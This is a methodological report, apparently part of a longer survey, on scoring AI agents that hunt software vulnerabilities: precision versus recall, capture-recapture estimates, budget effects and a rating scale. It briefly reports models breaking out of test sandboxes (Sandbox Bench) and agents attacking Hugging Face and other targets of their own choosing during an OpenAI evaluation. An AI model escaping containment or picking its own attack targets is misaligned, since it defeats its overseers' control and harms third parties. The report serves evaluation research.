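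OpenAI acknowledges that isolation can also fail. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. Astra's ten successes on Sandbox Bench were against the kind of programs that OpenAI uses as a first layer of protection, which shows why one barrier is not enough. OpenAI puts containers and virtual machines behind that layer.

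## How the cases compare and how such a test can be scored

The main tests of 2024 to 2026 differed in their targets, in how much help the systems got and in who checked the results. The comparison also includes DeepBinary, a benchmark in which seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel without source code or any hint of where to look. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for it. The last row of the table shows the results of the best-performing model, GPT-6 Sol.

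| Test | Target | Source of the flaws | Help given | Who confirmed the results | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | SQLite | Unknown | Recent changes, sorted by people | SQLite's developers | Not published | Unknown | Not published |
| Heelan's o3 runs, 2025 | Part of the Linux kernel | One flaw Heelan had found | The relevant code and the type of flaw | Heelan | About 22% | 8 of 100 runs found it | About 100,000 input tokens a run |
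| XBOW, 2025 | Live websites | Unknown | Each company's rules | The companies | 72%, or 49% without duplicates | Unknown | Not published |
| DARPA's final, 2025 | 24 open-source projects | 63 planted | Test drivers and often a list of changes | The organisers | No overall figure | 86% for seven systems together | $359,000 |
| CyberGym's open search with GPT-5, 2025 | 431 open-source projects | Unknown | Programs built for testing | The researchers | 22 new flaws from 56 crashes | Unknown | No separate figure |
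| Claude models, to November 2026 | Over 1,000 open-source projects | Unknown | Little after the first prompt | Mostly firms engaged by Anthropic | 94.2% of reviewed findings | Unknown | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD alone |
| Fort's first re-test, 2026 | One FreeBSD function | Known | The faulty function | Fort | Three of six models always flagged the fixed code too | All eight models found it | From $0.11 per million tokens |
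| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A browser and a kernel | Unknown | Source code, tools and web access | OpenAI's experts | Not published | Unknown | 41 and 12 hours, no price |
| DeepBinary with GPT-6 Sol, 2026 | 12 Windows kernel components | Present in December 2025, some fixed since | Disassembler and debugger | Automatic replay, a language model and the researchers | 84% | 16% of the flaws Microsoft later fixed | $4,318 |

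### Why precision is measurable and recall is not

A tester can measure precision by checking the reports, but measuring recall also requires knowing how many flaws went unreported. Lbath and colleagues point out that precision indicates how much human review the results still need. However, a cautious agent can score well on precision while finding very little, since an agent that reports one obvious flaw and stops has a precision of 100%.

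The precision figures in the table also follow different rules. Anthropic counts a duplicate report of a real flaw as correct, whereas Kim and colleagues count only the first report of each flaw. The seven models in their study sent 334 reports, of which 248 described distinct flaws and 28 were correct but repeated an earlier report. Precision is therefore 74% under their rule and 83% under Anthropic's.

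Scores also depend on the checking procedure. In DeepBinary, a program runs each proof of concept on four fresh copies of Windows, and GPT-6 Sol then judges whether the crash fits the agent's explanation. About a quarter of the accepted flaws caused a crash in only some of the four attempts, so a single attempt would have missed some of them. Of the 58 reports that failed, 33 lacked a required file or did not build. One model, Kimi K3, had a precision of 47%, but ten of its 32 reports failed because they took too long to build. If all ten had described real and distinct flaws, its precision would have been 78%.

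GPT-6 Sol thus judged a contest that it also won. To test it as a judge, Kim and colleagues paired 30 real crashes with false explanations, and the model rejected every explanation. Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well. The researchers wrote the false explanations, so agents' real mistakes may be harder to spot. However, human reviewers changed only 10 of the 334 verdicts.

An answer key built from public records can understate a system's precision, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has recorded. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) presents a system called Creed and examines its first finding for each of 50 functions. The key contained 23 of these findings, for a precision of 46%. Manual checks showed that another 14 were real, which raises precision to 74%.

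Some researchers measure the two quantities on different code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) uses 265 known flaws to test what tools can detect and 24 active projects to count false alarms. In the active projects, about 8% of 6,442 sampled warnings from conventional scanners and language models were correct. A tool's recall on known flaws may not carry over to the unknown flaws in other projects.

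### Planted flaws and later fixes

If planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, the share of planted flaws found gives an estimate of the share of natural flaws found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the method as a way to measure how well a company's own security testers do.

Using the detection rate for planted flaws to estimate how many natural flaws were missed can give a figure that is far too low. In DARPA's final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 25 natural ones. If they also found 86% of the natural flaws, the projects contained only about 29 and the systems missed four. Yet the developers of curl, one of the 24 projects, fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release the following year. Some of those may have been in newer code, but the systems almost certainly missed far more than four.

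A tester can check whether planted flaws are too easy by mixing in a few natural ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a few of the contest's 63 flaws were natural. The organisers had come across them while preparing the contest, or OSS-Fuzz had found them but nobody had reported them. If systems find the natural flaws less often, the recall figure for planted flaws is too high. With only a handful of natural flaws, however, a tester can detect only a very large difference.

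Flaws that are fixed later can serve as another partial answer key. Kim and colleagues used a December 2025 version of Windows and identified 228 flaws in it that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months. Together, the seven models found 58 of these (25%). This figure is slightly too high because it includes cases in which the fix blocked the agent's attack but didn't repair the flaw the agent had reported.

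An answer key built from later fixes contains only flaws that somebody found and the developers chose to fix, and these may not be typical. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PROBE*, using bugs in general, not only security flaws, from 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They collected 2,457 bugs that developers fixed over 18 months and had agents search the code as it was before the fixes. The best agent found 20.8% of them. But a panel of language models judged 84% of a sample of findings that didn't match those fixes to be real bugs. Even among bugs of the same type, two runs of one model typically agreed with each other about six times as often as they agreed with the developers' fixes. A low score against later fixes can therefore mean either that an agent finds few bugs or that it finds different ones from people.

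### Overlap between two searches

A tester can also estimate the total number of flaws from two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are in both sets. The second search found half of the first search's 40. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 100. The two searches found 70 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain unfound. In general, if the searches find *a* and *b* flaws with *c* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

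Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions counting software faults as another use and states the main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a security version in which one team reviews the code, leaves the flaws in place and waits to see how many of them a second team finds. Chance also affects the estimate. If there were 100 flaws, an overlap of 15 or 25 would not be surprising, and would give an estimate of 133 or 80.

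Two runs of the same model break the assumption because both tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each of which a run finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, each of which it finds 5% of the time. A typical run finds 18 easy flaws and 4 hard ones. Two runs have about 16 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 22 × 22 / 16, or about 30, although the program has 100 flaws.

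Real searches show the same error. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical searches of Pillow, a Python library for images, in which an agent using GPT-5 mini judged suspicious code. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, and the ten runs together produced 243 different ones. The paper's averages imply that two runs would share about 97 to 109 findings, so the formula would estimate a total of 165 to 187, far fewer than the agent reported. Many of the findings may be false, so this comparison tests the formula but doesn't establish how many flaws Pillow has.

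In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran several models twice on the same code and kept only the flaws that passed review. Of all the flaws a model found across its two runs, 35% to 83% appeared in both, depending on the model. If both runs found equally many, the formula implies that the least repeatable model had found 77% of all the flaws after two runs, and the most repeatable one 99%. The formula therefore makes a model that finds the same flaws each time appear to have missed almost none.

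Other errors raise the estimate. False reports vary more from run to run than real ones, so leaving them in makes the overlap look too small. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the models reported 158 distinct flaws that Snyk's own scanner had also found, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. Only 22 of the other 161 reports did. The overlap also looks too small when a tester doesn't recognise that two reports describe the same flaw. Kim and colleagues had five models reproduce ten known flaws. When they compared the other models' crashes with GPT-6 Sol's, the recorded sequence of function calls differed in 15 of 38 cases. If a program that compared these sequences missed shared flaws at that rate, the overlap in the first example would fall from 20 to 12 and the estimate would rise from 100 to 167.

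Comparing the flaws found by two different models, or by a model and a fuzzer, gives a better estimate of how many remain than comparing two runs of one model. In DeepBinary, 70 distinct flaws still worked on the September 2026 version of Windows, and more than one model found only 16 of them. This small overlap suggests that many remain. But the estimate will be too high if one model mostly searches the file system and another mostly searches the network code, because they will share few flaws even when each has found nearly everything in its own area.

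A related method helps decide whether another run is worth paying for. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it for fuzzing and treats each distinct error as a species, the idea behind the name of *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing as Species Discovery". If many species have appeared only once, there are probably more to find. In the Pillow experiment, 55 findings appeared in just one of the ten runs, so an eleventh run would add about 55 / 10, or five or six, new findings.

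None of these methods can count flaws that no available search would find. The repeated runs by Paina and colleagues fit a model with a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited. Lbath and colleagues cite two studies of real software with differing results: one found no clear sign of depletion in mature programs, and the other found a decline in OpenBSD's vulnerabilities after years of audits. An overlap estimate is therefore best read as the number of flaws that searches of this kind could find.

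### How the budget changes the result

If each run independently has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, all *n* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a flaw that one run in a thousand would find, with each run costing about $20, roughly what Anthropic paid per run in its search of OpenBSD.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw at least once |
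|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 1% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row, but a tester with a $2,000 budget would probably conclude that it cannot find the flaw, while one with $60,000 would probably conclude that it can.

It is hard to estimate the chance of finding a flaw per run from the results of a single search. If a flaw turns up once in 1,000 runs, the chance per run could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so a second search of the same size might be almost certain to find the flaw or almost certain to miss it. If 1,000 runs find nothing, the chance per run could still be as high as 0.3%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who can afford more runs could do.

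The formula also overestimates how many of a set of flaws repeated runs will find, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. In the Pillow experiment, a typical run produced 55% of the findings that eventually appeared. If every finding had been equally likely, three runs would have produced 91% of them, but they produced 76%.

A larger budget raises some models' scores more than others'. DeepBinary allowed each model three million output tokens per target. GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in the first million, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, while Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1. Sol had therefore found 2.8 times as many flaws as Grok after one million tokens and 4.6 times as many after three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the cheapest, at $11 per flaw compared with $37 for Sol, but it found only two flaws in its last million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced few more.

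The amount of reasoning has a similar effect. In Paina and colleagues' experiments, raising GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its cost from $8 to $131 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%. At its highest setting, Luna slightly outperformed the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which cost $678. Testing each model at only one setting could therefore have put either one ahead.

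### The survey's rating scale

In a survey led by the US standards institute NIST, Lbath and colleagues try to make such varied results comparable by rating each one separately for autonomy, correctness and evidence.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | The system contributes nothing to the task |
| A1 | It advises a person, who takes every action |
| A2 | It carries out specific steps that a person sets |
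| A3 | It plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | It completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | It chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods |
| C0 | Most results are wrong, so the autonomy level does not count |
| C1 | Most results are right |
| C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate exists |
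| C3 | The same, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| E1 | The developer's own claim |
| E2 | A claim with details that others can check |
| E3 | Confirmation by an independent party |

Having a person check the finished results does not lower the autonomy level, because that check is how correctness is measured. The table gives the main ratings as of 7 November 2026, based only on direct evidence from real software.

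| Who can use the system | Finding flaws | Writing patches | Checking patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the organisation that built it | A5, C1 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Selected partners | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Anyone who signs up | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A4, C1 |
| Anyone, with a downloadable model | A4, C2 | A2, C2 | A3, C1 |

The A5 rating comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face and other targets of their own choosing during OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026. The C3 rating belongs to Claude Mythos Preview.

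AI agents did most of the scoring. The researchers collected 53,057 sources, and agents read in full the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the ratings. An agent had to quote a supporting sentence for every value, and a program confirmed that 99.6% of the quotations were genuine. Two separate runs then scored each combination of task and access, and they agreed 83% of the time on whether a system had reached a given level. Other agents argued for higher or lower ratings before two of the researchers reviewed every step.

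When those two researchers first scored 16 combinations by hand, they agreed with the agents on only 10. They then wrote their preferences into the rules and had the agents score everything again, which raised agreement to 15. The higher agreement shows that the agents could follow the researchers' rules, but it is not an independent check of those rules. The agents were also Claude models rating some of Anthropic's own systems, which could have biased the scores. The human review only partly addresses that concern.

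The C3 rating also deserves some caution because it relies on the reviews in Anthropic's May update, and the survey counts the security firms as independent although Anthropic engaged them. The findings also came from many projects that had received very different amounts of scrutiny. In curl, which experts and fuzzers had examined for years, the maintainers accepted one of Mythos Preview's first five reports as a vulnerability.

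### Severity, targets and human effort

Counting flaws gives a harmless crash the same weight as a way to take over a machine. Kim and colleagues therefore also weight each flaw by the most that Microsoft's bounty programme would pay for that kind of problem. A flaw that gives an ordinary user full control is worth $8,000, while one that only crashes the machine is worth $500. Grok found more flaws than DeepSeek (25 to 19), but DeepSeek's were worth more in total ($68,000 to $57,500). These values are estimates, since Microsoft did not pay the sums.

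Severity also affects which flaws get the label "zero-day". Kim and colleagues use it for findings that still worked on the September 2026 version of Windows. Microsoft had not fixed these flaws, but it may have known about them. It had fixed most of the serious ones by then, so only 10 of the 64 most serious findings still worked, compared with 50 of the 70 that only caused a crash. The 146 distinct zero-days that the researchers announce, which include later experiments with Sol, are therefore mostly the less dangerous flaws that the models found.

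The choice of targets can decide a comparison. Three of the 12 Windows components read disk images, and they accounted for 75% of all the flaws. Sol found 99 flaws in those three, and Claude Opus 5 found 39. Each model found 17 in the other nine, so they would have tied in a test without the disk-image components. Tools also affect the score. Sol found 67% fewer flaws when the researchers took away its disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code.

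Companies often convey how hard a flaw was to find by giving its age, but age shows only when someone made the mistake, not how many experts have looked for it. Fort's cheap scan of FreeBSD found a memory error nearly as old as the flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. Even a record of who had read the code would be an imperfect guide to difficulty. For 77 of the 110 zero-day findings in DeepBinary's main comparison, another model had already examined the same function without reporting a flaw. Human readers probably miss flaws in much the same way.

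Hours of fuzzing, the number and cost of professional audits, and the bounties on offer are better measures of past effort on a program. A direct comparison between experts and an agent would be better still. Both would search the same version of a program for the same number of days, and reviewers would judge the reports without knowing who wrote them. None of the tests in the opening table included such a comparison. XBOW's first place on HackerOne comes closest, but XBOW could test far more sites than a person can.

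Any such comparison would also need to look at the kinds of bug found, because two equal totals could reflect quite different abilities. In Paina and colleagues' data, wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the bugs that developers fixed. Missing support for a valid type of input made up 8% and 18%, respectively.

### What a credible report should state

To judge a claim about a model's ability, a reader needs at least the following:

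- every program searched, with its version and how the testers chose it, including those in which the search found nothing
- the model, harness, tools and hints, and any point at which a person stepped in
- the number of runs per target, the tokens or money spent, and how much the results varied between runs
- the number of suspected flaws, reports, duplicates, rejections and reports still awaiting a decision
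- who judged the reports, who paid them, and whether duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix count as real
- the severity that maintainers assigned, and whether the agent produced a crash or a working exploit
- the date when the model's training data ended, and the result of a search for earlier reports and near copies of each flaw
- any estimate of recall, with the planted flaws, later fixes or overlapping searches behind it
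- the names of the flaws, or hashes of the reports until the developers have released fixes

DeepBinary comes closer to this than the other tests in the table, but its main comparison ran each model only once per target. The researchers repeated the search only with Sol, using a smaller budget. Across three repeats with the same tools, Sol's highest and lowest totals differed by as much as 21% of the average. That difference is small compared with the gap between Sol's 116 flaws and Grok's 25, but large enough to reverse the order of Kimi K3, with 15, and GLM 5.3, with 13.
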